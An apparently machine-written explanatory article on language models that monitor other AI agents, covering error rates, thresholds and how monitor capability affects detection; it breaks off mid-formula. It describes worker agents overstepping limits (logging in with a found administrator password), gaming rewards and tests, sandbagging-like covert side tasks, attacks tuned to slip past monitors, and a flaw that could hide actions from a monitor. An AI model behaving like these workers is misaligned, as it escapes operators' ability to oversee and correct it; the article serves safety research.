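# Language models as monitors of other AI agents: how monitor quality depends on model capability

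## What a monitor agent does and how its quality is measured

A monitor agent is a language model that reads the activity of other AI agents and judges whether it contains misbehaviour. These worker agents are also language models. They use tools to run commands, edit files, open web pages and send messages, sometimes for hours without anyone watching. They already produce too much activity for people to review by hand, as The Indian Express noted in a 2026 account of incidents at OpenAI and other companies, so developers increasingly use another model to review it. The monitor passes suspicious cases to a human operator, the person or team responsible for the system, who can stop the workers.

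For example, an online shop might leave three coding agents working overnight. One fixes bugs in the checkout page, another writes tests, and the third releases finished code to the live site. They message one another about what is ready. A fourth model, the monitor, reads their work and messages, and an engineer is on call. The release agent's upload keeps failing, so it searches the server for a different password, finds an administrator's and prepares to log in with it without authorisation. The monitor should wake the engineer for this but not for the thousands of ordinary commands around it.

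An agent could act as the one in the story did without being malicious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the monitor that the AI company built for its coding agent, reports an almost identical case from an internal incident log, in which an agent met a login error and began searching for other access tokens. It lists four possible causes of a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager and take initiative that the user would not approve, it may misjudge how far the effects reach, instructions that someone planted in a file or web page may hijack it, or it may pursue a goal of its own.

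### From transcript to alarm

The monitor's input is a transcript of the worker's messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Developers differ on how much of it to give the monitor. *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard options as the tool calls alone, the chain of thought alone (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers), or both, with tool outputs added where they help. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, monitors caught a GPT-5 worker's covert side tasks 52% of the time on average without its chain of thought and 80% with it.

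More input can also make a monitor worse. Anthropic's monitor gets only the user's messages and the worker's tool calls. The company removes the worker's own prose so that the worker cannot persuade the monitor to approve its actions, and removes tool outputs because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. When Anthropic put both back, the monitor performed worse on the company's test set of overeager actions. However, removing them also means that if a worker cancels a job the user never named, the monitor cannot tell whether the worker looked the job up or invented it.

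A monitor's prompt specifies what to look for in the transcript. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a monitor as a model plus a prompt, so the same model with a new prompt is a new monitor. METR instructed its monitor to check whether the worker was pursuing a task other than its assigned one, and gave examples such as backdoors in code. The monitor was not to flag anything the assigned task would normally involve, even hacking. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) uses a narrower prompt, written for a worker in a team chat with another agent. The monitor gets the operator's rule, the task and the history so far, and checks whether the worker has shared protected information where the rule forbids it, or has offered to. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that many organisations never write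 such a rule down, and that their monitors then check against a vague sense of good behaviour.

The monitor usually reasons in text and then gives a suspicion score, a number that rises with the likelihood of misbehaviour. METR used a scale of 0 to 1, and Ben-Levi and colleagues used 0 to 100. Unlike a yes-or-no verdict, a score lets the operator decide afterwards how much suspicion is enough to raise an alarm. Asking for a score also seems to improve the model's judgments. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* reports that a scale of 1 to 10 did significantly better than a yes-or-no verdict when false alarms had to stay rare.

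A run counts as suspicious if the monitor's score for it reaches a threshold. Developers set the threshold by running the monitor on work they know to be harmless. METR let its worker agents do only their assigned tasks, scored those runs, and set the threshold so that 5% of them would count as suspicious. For one worker, a GPT-5 monitor's threshold was 0.12. The monitor gave a run that contained a covert side task a score of 0.03, so the run passed. Thresholds set this way are imprecise because they depend on few runs. METR points out that with 120 harmless runs, about six determine the threshold.

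Sometimes no score threshold keeps false alarms within the allowed limit. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), one monitor either gave the maximum score of 100 or refused to answer on between 4.6% and 11.9% of harmless steps in one test environment. Even flagging only the top of the scale would have produced more false alarms than a limit of 1% or 2% allows.

A score above the threshold raises an alarm. Depending on the system, the monitor's alarm may block the action, pause the worker, withdraw its access to a tool, or escalate the case to a stronger model or a human for a decision. Anthropic's system first sends the worker the reason for the block and lets it look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops the worker and escalates to the human.

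### Before the action or after the session

In the shop, the monitor could read the login command before it runs or the whole night's transcript at seven in the morning. A monitor that judges each action in advance can prevent harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives examples from within the company. One worker, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, tried to use a role with full administrative control. Another was about to shut down processes on roughly two thousand computing units and delete training jobs in progress. The monitor stopped both. Anthropic also reports that its monitor blocked 89% of a set of dangerous commands, while paid human testers clicking through approval prompts caught 13.6%. These are a vendor's figures for its own product.

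A monitor that judges actions in advance must work quickly, because the worker waits for every verdict. It must also judge each action without knowing what the worker will do next. For example, a command that writes a file may look ordinary until a later command runs that file.

A monitor that reads the finished transcript can see how the steps fit together, but it cannot undo them. In the morning the engineer can change the password and find out what the release agent touched, but can't get back customer records that left the server at two o'clock. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes this second arrangement as the one frontier AI companies use for their internal agents. Monitors flag transcripts of actions already executed, and human reviewers then decide whether the activity is concerning. The delay between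 an act and its discovery is then a separate measure of quality, and GovAI recommends that companies publish it. A monitor that finds a theft in ten minutes can limit the damage, while one with a two-week backlog cannot, even if both find the same share of thefts.

### Error rates and the threshold

A monitor can make two kinds of mistake. It can let misbehaviour pass, or it can flag harmless work. Counting both over a set of cases whose true nature is known gives the basic measures:

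$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{misbehaviour flagged}}{\text{all misbehaviour}}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{harmless cases flagged}}{\text{all harmless cases}}$$

The detection rate is also called recall or the true positive rate, and the false-alarm rate is also called the false positive rate. The miss rate is 100% minus the detection rate, so a monitor that detects 80% misses 20%. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AutoMonitor-Bench* that both kinds of error are worth reporting because each miss is a potential harm, while frequent false alarms interrupt useful work and overwhelm the people who must check them. Either rate alone is easy to make perfect, since a monitor that flags everything has a detection rate of 100% and one that flags nothing never raises a false alarm.

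Between those extremes, lowering one rate usually raises the other, as in Anthropic's two-stage monitor. A fast first filter, told to block when in doubt, wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage, which reasons about whatever the filter caught, cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The rates are based on 10,000 harmless actions but only 52 dangerous ones, which all came from real sessions, so a single case moves the miss rate by about two percentage points.

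Since the two rates pull against each other, the aim needs a constraint. Ben-Levi and colleagues write it as an optimisation problem, which in simplified notation is

$$\text{maximise } \Pr[\text{score} > \text{threshold} \mid \text{misbehaviour}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr[\text{score} > \text{threshold} \mid \text{harmless}] \le \alpha$$

The vertical bar means "given that". The first probability is the detection rate and the second is the false-alarm rate, so the formula selects the monitor that catches the most misbehaviour while flagging at most a share α of harmless cases. The humans set α according to how many false alarms they have time to check. If the shop's engineers can look into 20 a day and the agents run 10,000 sessions a day, α is about 0.2%.

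Researchers who want to compare monitors without choosing a threshold use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUROC summarizes performance across every possible threshold, including ones no operator would use because they would flag half of all harmless work. A monitor can therefore have a fairly high AUROC and still raise too many false alarms to be deployed. In Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage*, which presents a 2025 benchmark, the best monitor had an AUROC of 0.87 but would have flagged more than one in five harmless actions in order to catch most sabotage. For this reason, many studies also report the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, often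 5%.

All these figures describe the monitor alone. The full system can catch fewer attacks, because later filters may discard what the monitor flags. GovAI observes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attack transcripts, but not how many of the flagged transcripts pass those filters and reach a person.

### When misbehaviour is rare

Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high when misbehaviour is as rare as it is in real work. Suppose 10 of 10,000 daily sessions contain misbehaviour, and the monitor has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It catches 8 of the 10 and also flags about 500 of the other 9,990. The operator receives about 508 alarms, of which under 2% are real. Reading them all at five minutes each would take about 42 hours.

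The share of alarms that are real is the monitor's precision. If $d$ is the detection rate, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ the share of cases that contain misbehaviour (the base rate), then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

When $\pi$ is small, precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. A monitor that caught all 10 cases with the same 5% false-alarm rate would still have a precision just under 2%. Keeping the detection rate at 80% and cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.4% would leave about 40 false alarms a day, and one alarm in six would be real. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad cases, 94% of the original monitor's alarms would be correct. Such test sets are common. AutoMonitor-Bench, for example, pairs each of its 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a harmless counterpart. This design is sound for measuring the two error rates, but the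 precision measured on it doesn't apply where misbehaviour is rare.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 and calculated that it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one if attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them. At a base rate of 0.1%, as in the shop example, its precision would drop to 0.4%. Several of the detectors also flagged harmless cases more often when they resembled attacks than when they were ordinary. A false-alarm rate measured on easy examples will therefore be too low for a monitor that has to watch harmless activity resembling attacks, such as the use of system administrators' tools.

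*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can foresee an agent's misbehaviour, sets a standard that accounts for the base rate. It assumes that 8% of cases are bad, a figure borrowed from the rate of malicious user requests because no better one was available. It requires a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%, and describes these limits as lenient. By the formula above, a monitor that just met them would have a false-alarm rate below 3%. No model in the test met both limits.

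The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as one case. If errors are independent, a rate of 0.4% per action gives about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm in a session of 100 actions. Anthropic can tolerate this because a false alarm in its system normally makes the worker retry only once, but it would be too frequent for a system that woke an engineer each time.

### Three reasons for a miss

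A low detection rate does not reveal why the monitor missed what it missed, and the remedies differ.

A monitor may be unable to see a problem even when it notices the action, because it fails to recognise the action as wrong. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion, but wrongly concluded that something the user had said permitted it.

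A monitor could also, in principle, recognise misbehaviour but be unwilling to report it, and so give it a low score. The formula of Ben-Levi and colleagues excludes this possibility by assuming that the monitor is aligned and reliable. The closest behaviour in recent measurements is refusal to answer, which is not concealment. In *Telling FIBS*, Claude Opus 5.5 as monitor refused to answer on about half of one worker's harmful steps and about 5% of its harmless ones. Because refusals were informative here, the study counted each one as the highest possible suspicion. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* instead gave each refusal a middling score of 5 out of 10. The same model could therefore seem vigilant or negligent depending on how a study scores refusals.

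Finally, the evidence may never reach the monitor. Some of METR's transcripts were too long for the older models, and the study recorded a score of 0 for each, which affected 23% of the runs given to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Flaws in the surrounding software can also keep evidence from the monitor. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, inspected OpenAI's internal monitoring and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

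A developer can investigate why a monitor missed a case by changing one thing at a time. If the same model catches the case when given the full record, the original record lacked the necessary evidence. If a stronger model catches it from the same record, the first model was probably not capable enough. It is harder to establish that a model was unwilling to report the case, because a model that hides what it recognises may return the same low score as one that recognises nothing.

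"Stronger" and "more capable" here refer to general ability across tasks. METR, for example, ranks models by time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes about half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. A model's general ability may not match its skill at monitoring. Scale AI reports that after further training on a small set of security transcripts, GPT-4o approached and sometimes exceeded more powerful models as a monitor, though this training was specifically for monitoring.

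## How detection varies with the monitor model

Researchers test whether more capable models make better monitors by giving several models the same cases and comparing their error rates. More capable models usually do better, but there are many exceptions, some large enough to matter when choosing a monitor.

### The same cases for 22 monitors

Yang and colleagues tested 12 proprietary and 10 open-source models as monitors on the 3,010 cases in AutoMonitor-Bench, which cover three kinds of misbehaviour. In 1,172 cases, the monitor must judge whether the worker broke a safety rule or exceeded its permissions, for example by answering a harmful request or writing insecure code. Another 962 cases concern sycophancy and bias, where a misleading hint pulls the worker towards a wrong answer. For example, a maths problem might include a remark that the user is certain the answer is D. They kept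 such a case only if the model that produced it had answered correctly without the hint and switched to the wrong answer with it, so that poor maths would not count as misbehaviour.

The remaining 876 cases concern specification gaming, in which the worker satisfies the measure of success but defeats its purpose, for example by writing a test's expected answers into a program. Two reviewers had to agree that a response was gaming and not a bad attempt.

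Each monitor read the request and the response and reported only whether it had detected misbehaviour. Because the monitors gave no suspicion score, the results also depend on each model's threshold for reporting misbehaviour.

Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two inexpensive proprietary models, had among the lowest miss rates. Most of the open-source models missed a large share of the misbehaviour, and the very small Qwen3-0.6B and the older Mixtral 8x7B ranked poorly.

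Some of this spread doesn't reflect skill, because a model can lower its miss rate just by flagging more. Across the 22 models, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate had a correlation of −0.54, so monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. If the models had differed only in how readily they flagged, the correlation would have been close to −1. Differences in false-alarm rates account for roughly 29% of the variation in miss rates (the square of −0.54). The rest presumably comes partly from differences in how well the models distinguish good cases from bad.

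A simple way to allow for readiness to flag is to subtract one rate from the other:

$$J = \text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}$$

Youden's J is the percentage of misbehaviour a monitor catches minus the percentage of harmless cases it flags. A monitor that flagged 70% of all cases at random would catch 70% of the misbehaviour and flag 70% of the harmless cases, so its J would be 0. A perfect monitor would have a J of 100 percentage points.

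Yang and colleagues give exact rates for four of their monitors. Each cell in the table shows the miss rate followed by the false-alarm rate, except in the last column, which shows J calculated from the overall rates.

| Monitor | Safety and permissions | Sycophancy and bias | Specification gaming | All cases | J (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% / 40% | 24% / 18% | 21% / 55% | 15% / 36% | 49 |
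| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% / 47% | 33% / 21% | 10% / 65% | 17% / 41% | 42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% / 29% | 29% / 25% | 18% / 50% | 36% / 32% | 32 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% / 52% | 49% / 14% | 38% / 47% | 30% / 39% | 31 |

GPT-4o-mini missed more harmful cases than Qwen3-14B, though the two were about equally good at telling harmful cases from harmless ones. All four monitors flagged roughly a third or more of the harmless cases, far above the 5% limit that many other studies use. The harmless responses are probably harder to judge correctly than ordinary work, because they answer the same requests as the harmful ones, including the misleading hints. Still, this many false alarms would make the monitors unusable for an operator.

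### Larger models

In AutoMonitor-Bench, the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model family, both stood out for their many false alarms. The larger version is much more capable in general, but switching to it would not have given the operator a usable monitor.

In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, larger models were much better at detecting insecure code but only slightly better at other tasks. The 4-billion-parameter Instruct version missed 59% of the insecure code, and the 8-billion version missed 15%. The 14-billion version performed about the same, missing 14% of safety and permission violations overall. Gains on specification gaming were small: the 4-billion version missed 49%, the 8-billion version 37% or 43% depending on the task, and the 14-billion version 38%. False alarms didn't fall with size either. On safety and permission cases, the 8-billion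 version flagged about 40% of the harmless responses and the 14-billion version 52%. The 4-billion version belongs to a different release, so the comparison is imperfect.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) found a similar flattening in the older Qwen2.5 family. Monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters read the chains of thought of eight models that had learned to exploit loopholes in maths tasks. Larger monitors had higher F1 scores, which combine detection rate and precision, in every setting. But the 72-billion-parameter monitor scored only slightly higher than the 14-billion one, despite being about five times the size. This suggests diminishing returns, though three sizes are too few to fit a curve.

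Models differed more clearly on better-hidden misbehaviour. Ben-Levi and colleagues chose six inexpensive monitors, all markedly weaker than the worker, Claude Opus 4.6. In 1,037 transcripts, the worker did an ordinary system-administration job while secretly carrying out a harmful task. The transcripts left out the worker's reasoning and came from *MonitoringBench*, a 2026 benchmark by Jotautaitė and colleagues. That team had refined the attacks against three monitor models to make the attacks look less suspicious.

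Each monitor worked in two stages. It first picked out at least ten steps that deserved a closer look, and then scored only those. Without any assistance, the monitors included the true attack step in their selection this often:

| Monitor | True attack step selected |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 64.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 77.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93.3% |
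| Qwen3.6-Flash | 93.6% |

A monitor may select the right step and then give it a low score, so these figures are not detection rates. But the two weakest monitors left out the central step in about a third of the attacks, and the scoring stage can hardly recognise an attack without that step.

A gap between monitors remained even when Ben-Levi and colleagues added identical hints to the transcripts. They tested three of the monitors this way on a smaller set of 200 attacks and 200 harmless runs. At a 5% false-alarm rate, GPT-4.1-mini caught 18% of the attacks, GPT-5.4-mini 43% and Qwen3.6-Flash 51%. GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6-Flash had the same AUROC, 0.81, so the difference between them appears only when the operator requires a low false-alarm rate. With 200 attacks, some of that eight-point difference could be chance, but both monitors beat GPT-4.1-mini by too much for chance to explain.

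### Reasoning before the verdict

Some models answer immediately, while others first write out a chain of thought. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model comes in both forms, called Instruct and Thinking, and in AutoMonitor-Bench the Instruct version missed markedly more misbehaviour than the Thinking version. A monitor that reasons first can work out what the request allowed and compare the response with it before answering, which presumably explains much of the difference. The two versions were also trained differently, which may explain some of it.

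Other models gained less. DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-V3.1 had similar miss rates in the same test, although only DeepSeek-Reasoner is built to reason at length.

A cleaner comparison switches reasoning on and off in the same model. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) did this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using two models to monitor a small coding model during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks repeatedly and learns from the rewards it receives. The tasks contained a loophole that let the coding model collect the reward without solving the problem, and the coding model lost reward whenever the monitor flagged it. By the end of training, Qwen3 235B was a more accurate monitor with reasoning than without it, while GLM 5.1 was less accurate with reasoning. The reasoning version of GLM 5.1 seems to have been easier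 to mislead in some respects. A developer therefore can't assume that turning on reasoning will make a particular monitor more accurate.

Models also differ in how much they reason, and comparisons between them often confuse this with capability. In the test by Ben-Levi and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini wrote about 1,200 tokens (word fragments) per transcript, and GLM-4.5-Air and MiniMax-M2.5 about 3,000 each. Qwen3.6-Flash wrote 5,700, GPT-5.4-mini 11,800 and Claude Haiku 4.5 14,600. The three models that wrote the most also picked out the attack step most often. The extra reasoning may have helped them, or they may be better models that also write more. Running each model at several levels of reasoning effort would separate the two explanations.

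### The prompt can change the ranking

A ranking of monitors under one prompt may not hold under another. Yang and colleagues repeated their test with a prompt that required the monitor to quote evidence for any accusation. Gemini 2.5 Flash then missed 7% of the misbehaviour, down from 15%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%. Qwen3-14B's miss rate fell to 20% and its false-alarm rate fell to 36%. As a result, Qwen3-14B went from the lowest J of the four monitors in the first table to the highest, at 44 points, while Gemini dropped from 49 points to 35.

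Better instructions can also narrow the differences in detection rates between models. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested models that decide whether a coding agent's action is allowed under a written policy. With a policy text built on definitions, thirteen of these models caught between 73.5% and 89.4% of violations. With a text that included examples, twelve of the thirteen caught between 94% and 98.5%. The other caught 87%, which was still a larger share of violations than nine of the thirteen had caught without examples. False-alarm rates fell for every model, from at most 3% to at most 1.5%.

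The stronger version of a product still did better under either text. Under the definitions, Liquid's d1-ultra caught 87.8% of violations with a false-alarm rate of 1.6%, while its d1 caught 82.9% with a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. With examples, the detection gap narrowed, with d1-ultra at 98.0% and d1 at 95.5%. Capability apparently matters most when the monitor has to work out for itself what counts as a violation.

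### Which misbehaviour the monitors miss

In AutoMonitor-Bench, Yang and colleagues found that monitors caught safety and permission violations most easily and often missed sycophancy. This ranking is based on miss rates and leaves out false alarms, which the four monitors with exact figures seldom raised about sycophancy. Three of those four, all but DeepSeek-V3, had a higher J, which counts both misses and false alarms, on sycophancy than on either of the other kinds of misbehavior. The four monitors tended not to flag a worker as swayed by a hint, but they were not especially bad at telling good cases from bad ones.

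Three of the four monitors had the most trouble with specification gaming. DeepSeek-V3 missed only 10% of it but also flagged 65% of the harmless counterparts, for a J of 25 points. Qwen3-14B's J was only 15 points. GPT-4o-mini, the exception, caught 82% of the gaming but only 51% of the safety and permission violations, which are supposed to be easier to detect. Its overall miss rate of 36% therefore understates the problem for an operator who mainly worries about insecure code.

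### Frontier models as monitors

AutoMonitor-Bench mostly covered models priced below $10 per million output tokens and left out the most expensive ones. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested leading models of January 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models read 517 coding transcripts, which averaged 26 messages each. About half contained a reward hack, in which the worker exploited a flaw in how its work was judged.

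When the models read one transcript at a time, GPT-5.2 scored highest at 45%, followed by Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, at 37%. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower, which was surprising for Opus because it led the group on coding benchmarks. Each score is the average of the F1 for hacked transcripts and the F1 for harmless ones, not a detection rate. Random guessing would score about 50% on an even mix of cases. Opus scored below that because it hardly ever raised an alarm. All of its alarms were correct, but it missed most of the hacks.

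Lack of ability cannot fully explain Opus 4.5's result. When Opus read ten transcripts together and could compare them, its score rose by 34 percentage points, the largest gain of any model. A suspicion score with an adjustable threshold might have shown how much Opus had noticed but not reported. Opus also generated the transcripts, so its result might be different on another model's work.

The best monitors in this test also tended to make the same mistakes. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with one another on 90.9% of cases, about as often as a single model agreed with itself across three runs (90.1%).

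Even frontier models had trouble with hacks that a monitor can recognise only by understanding the purpose of the work, such as misuse of a tool or of leaked information. Deshpande and colleagues tested whether a monitor that detected a hack could also identify its type. Scores ranged from 0 to 0.4 out of 1 for these hacks, and from 0.6 to 0.95 for mechanical hacks, such as altering a test. Human reviewers did well on both.

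*PROBE* (2026) tested newer models on a related skill, finding bugs in software. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, searched for bugs that the software's maintainers had fixed in the past, and none found more than 21% of them. Here too, the models that detected more did so largely by flagging more. The share of bugs a model found had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of findings it reported, while precision varied much less. Some of the cheapest models, among them DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna at a very high reasoning effort, had a better F1 than GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort, for less than a fifth of the cost. Each configuration ran only once, and looking for accidental bugs differs from watching an agent, so this is only indirect evidence about monitors.

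### Short cases and workers that adapt

Most of the requests and responses in AutoMonitor-Bench are between a few dozen and several thousand tokens long. The monitors in the test by Ben-Levi and colleagues read more than 30,000 tokens per transcript on average, and a night of work by several agents could be much longer. AutoMonitor-Bench is therefore good evidence about how models judge a single response, but weaker evidence about how they monitor an agent at work. The models tested in AutoMonitor-Bench also date from around the start of 2026 or earlier, and developers have since replaced many of them.

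Such tests also use fixed cases, whereas a worker in training can adapt to the monitor. Wong and colleagues compared four monitors: Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. All four were about equally accurate on a fixed set of cases, but once the worker began to learn from their verdicts, the more capable monitors tended to lose less accuracy. A worker trained under GLM 5.1 could then properly solve 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for one trained under Qwen3 235B.

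However, the more capable monitors also lost accuracy. After some workers adapted to Qwen3 235B, its accuracy on their output dropped by 43%. The other three monitors were not used in the training, but their accuracy on the same output was also 30% to 34% lower. These figures come from three training runs and have wide margins of error, and Wong and colleagues call for tests with more monitors.

The evidence that more capable models make better monitors is strongest when the capability gap is large or the misbehaviour is well hidden, as with the six monitors studied by Ben-Levi and colleagues. Between models of similar capability, the prompt and how readily the model flags behaviour can matter more. A developer choosing between two such models would learn more by running both on transcripts from the system they will monitor, with the intended prompt and at a false-alarm rate the operator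 can handle, than by comparing their general benchmark scores.

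## Why weaker monitors miss misbehaviour

To raise an alarm about a harmful action, a monitor has to find the action in the transcript, work out what it does, connect it with earlier actions, discount any innocent explanation the worker gives, and assign a suspicion score above the threshold. A weak model can fail at any of these steps, and every failure looks the same to the human operator, who gets no alarm.

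### Five steps to an alarm

Suppose the monitor at the online shop reads the whole night's transcript at 7:00 a.m. At 1:10 a.m., the release agent opened a configuration file that happened to contain an administrator's password. At 3:40 a.m., after several failed uploads, it used that password to log in to the live site and finish the release. In a note, it described the login as a switch to the deployment account.

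The monitor first has to notice the login, which is one line among several thousand. Ben-Levi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sam Martin and Fabien Roger in which monitors became less accurate as the harmless text around a dangerous action grew.

The monitor then has to work out what the command did. The engineer had allowed the agent to upload code, but this login also gave it control over customer records. A model that knows little about servers may mistake the login for an ordinary part of a release.

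Even a model that correctly interprets the command may not flag it in isolation, because administrators log in all the time. To detect the problem, the monitor has to connect the login with the file the agent opened two and a half hours earlier and recognise that nobody gave the agent that password.

In its note, the agent gives an innocent explanation for the login. The monitor should check that explanation against the engineer's instructions, because an agent can't authorise its own actions. A monitor that accepts the explanation without checking it will conclude that the login was routine.

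Finally, the monitor may get all of this right and still give the transcript a suspicion score of only 40 out of 100, perhaps because the release worked and no data seems to have left the server. If the alert threshold is 60, the monitor won't report the misbehaviour.

If the monitor needs every step and succeeds at each one independently, its detection rate is the product of the five success rates:

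$$d = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5$$

If a monitor must get five independent steps right to catch misbehaviour, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time would catch 59% of the misbehaviour, and one that gets each step right 80% of the time would catch 33%. Real steps are not independent, and a monitor can sometimes reach the right score in fewer steps, but the calculation shows how a modest difference in ability could become a large difference in detection.

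### Where six weak monitors failed

Ben-Levi and colleagues examined the misses of the six inexpensive monitors described in the previous section. They took 200 attacks that each monitor had missed, before the monitors received any assistance, and had Claude Opus 5 sort them. Opus 5 read the monitor's written reasoning alongside a description of the real attack, including the innocent explanation the worker had offered. The pooled results were:

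| What the monitor's reasoning contained | Missed attacks |
|---|---|
| Undetected: no mention of the harmful behaviour | 621 |
| Partly detected: only some components of the attack | 34 |
| Explained away: the full harmful effect, then an innocent explanation that the monitor accepted | 273 |
| Scored too low: the full harmful effect and no accepted excuse, but a score below the threshold | 272 |

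In the last two groups, which make up 545 of the 1,200 misses (45%), the monitor had seen the behaviour, so better searching alone would not have prevented these misses.

A rough calculation suggests that the undetected attacks include some where the monitor failed to find the harmful action and others where it found the action but failed to understand it. On average, the six monitors left the central attack step out of their selection in about 19% of attacks. Even with assistance, they missed at least about half of the attacks, so leaving out the step could explain at most about two fifths of the misses. Undetected attacks made up more than half of the misses. In the undetected attacks not explained by leaving out the step, the monitor apparently selected it but did not recognise it as harmful.

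When each step of an attack looks harmless in isolation, a monitor that fails to connect the steps will usually detect nothing, and the attack counts as undetected. The 34 partly detected attacks are only those in which the monitor flagged one part as suspicious and missed another. Their small number therefore does not show that weak monitors are good at connecting steps.

Opus 5 counted a miss as explained away if the monitor decided the action was innocent for any reason, for example because the user had authorised it, it was close enough to the task, or it was an accident. Anthropic found the same pattern in its coding monitor's misses.

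The transcripts did not include the worker's chain of thought, so it could not have caused these errors. A worker can also present an action as harmless in a code comment or file name. The monitors' prompt included a warning about this and an instruction to doubt such labels by default, but the monitors still accepted an innocent explanation in 273 of the sampled misses.

The group of attacks scored too low is partly a leftover category, because it includes every miss where the monitor named the full effect and did not accept an excuse. Some of these low scores may also result from the prompt. Monitors were instructed to score a plausible overreach below 75, even if it did real damage, and to reserve scores of 90 and above for cases with separate evidence of bad intent. A monitor that recognised an unauthorised change but could not show bad intent was therefore following instructions when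 it gave a score of 60.

Ben-Levi and colleagues set each monitor's threshold from its scores on 620 harmless runs, so those scores determine whether a 60 is high enough to catch the attack. If a monitor often gives harmless administration work a 65, its threshold will be above 60 and it will miss the attack. The monitor has to score the attack above nearly all harmless runs, which is harder than deciding that something is wrong with the attack.

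Scores also vary by chance. Ben-Levi and colleagues note that their monitors could score the same evidence very differently on repeated runs, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. An attack that scores near the threshold might therefore be caught on one run and missed on the next.

To find out at which stage a weak model reduces detection most, they also replaced the model at one stage at a time. These tests used the smaller set of 200 attacks with hints, of which GPT-4.1-mini alone had caught 18%. The detection rate was 31% when Qwen3.6-Flash selected the steps and GPT-4.1-mini scored them. It was 46% when GPT-4.1-mini selected and Qwen3.6-Flash scored, close to the 51% that Qwen3.6-Flash reached alone. The pattern was similar when GPT-5.4-mini replaced GPT-4.1-mini, with rates of 21% when it only selected, 35% when it only scored and 43% when it did both.

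The hints pointed to suspicious steps, which made selecting them easier than it would normally be. Even so, most of the attacks that had gone undetected without hints still received too low a score with them. This fits the counts above, and it suggests that a list of suspicious steps can't replace the capability needed to judge the evidence.

Only one model sorted the misses into these categories, and it relied on the monitors' written reasoning, which may not fully reflect how they arrived at their scores. The sample contains 200 misses from every monitor, so a fairly good monitor counts as much toward the totals as a poor one.

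### Misread evidence and absent evidence

A monitor can also give a low score because the transcript doesn't yet justify a higher one. Distinguishing this from poor judgment requires an estimate, independent of any monitor, of how much the transcript reveals. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make one.

The worker agents carried out tasks in AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated services for banking, team chat, office work and travel. During each task, the worker read a tool output in which an attacker had planted an instruction, such as to send money to the attacker's account. The worker sometimes followed the instruction and sometimes ignored it. A monitor read the worker's reasoning up to a certain point and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely the worker was to follow the instruction. The monitor's prompt stated what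 the planted instruction asked for.

Jia and colleagues replayed each run up to the moment when the worker had just read the planted instruction, and then let the worker continue several times from there. If the worker always obeyed or always refused from a given starting point, the situation had already settled the outcome. If the results differed, something that happened later settled it. They express this as a share of the total variation in outcomes:

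$$V = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[p(s)]}{\bar{y}\,(1-\bar{y})}$$

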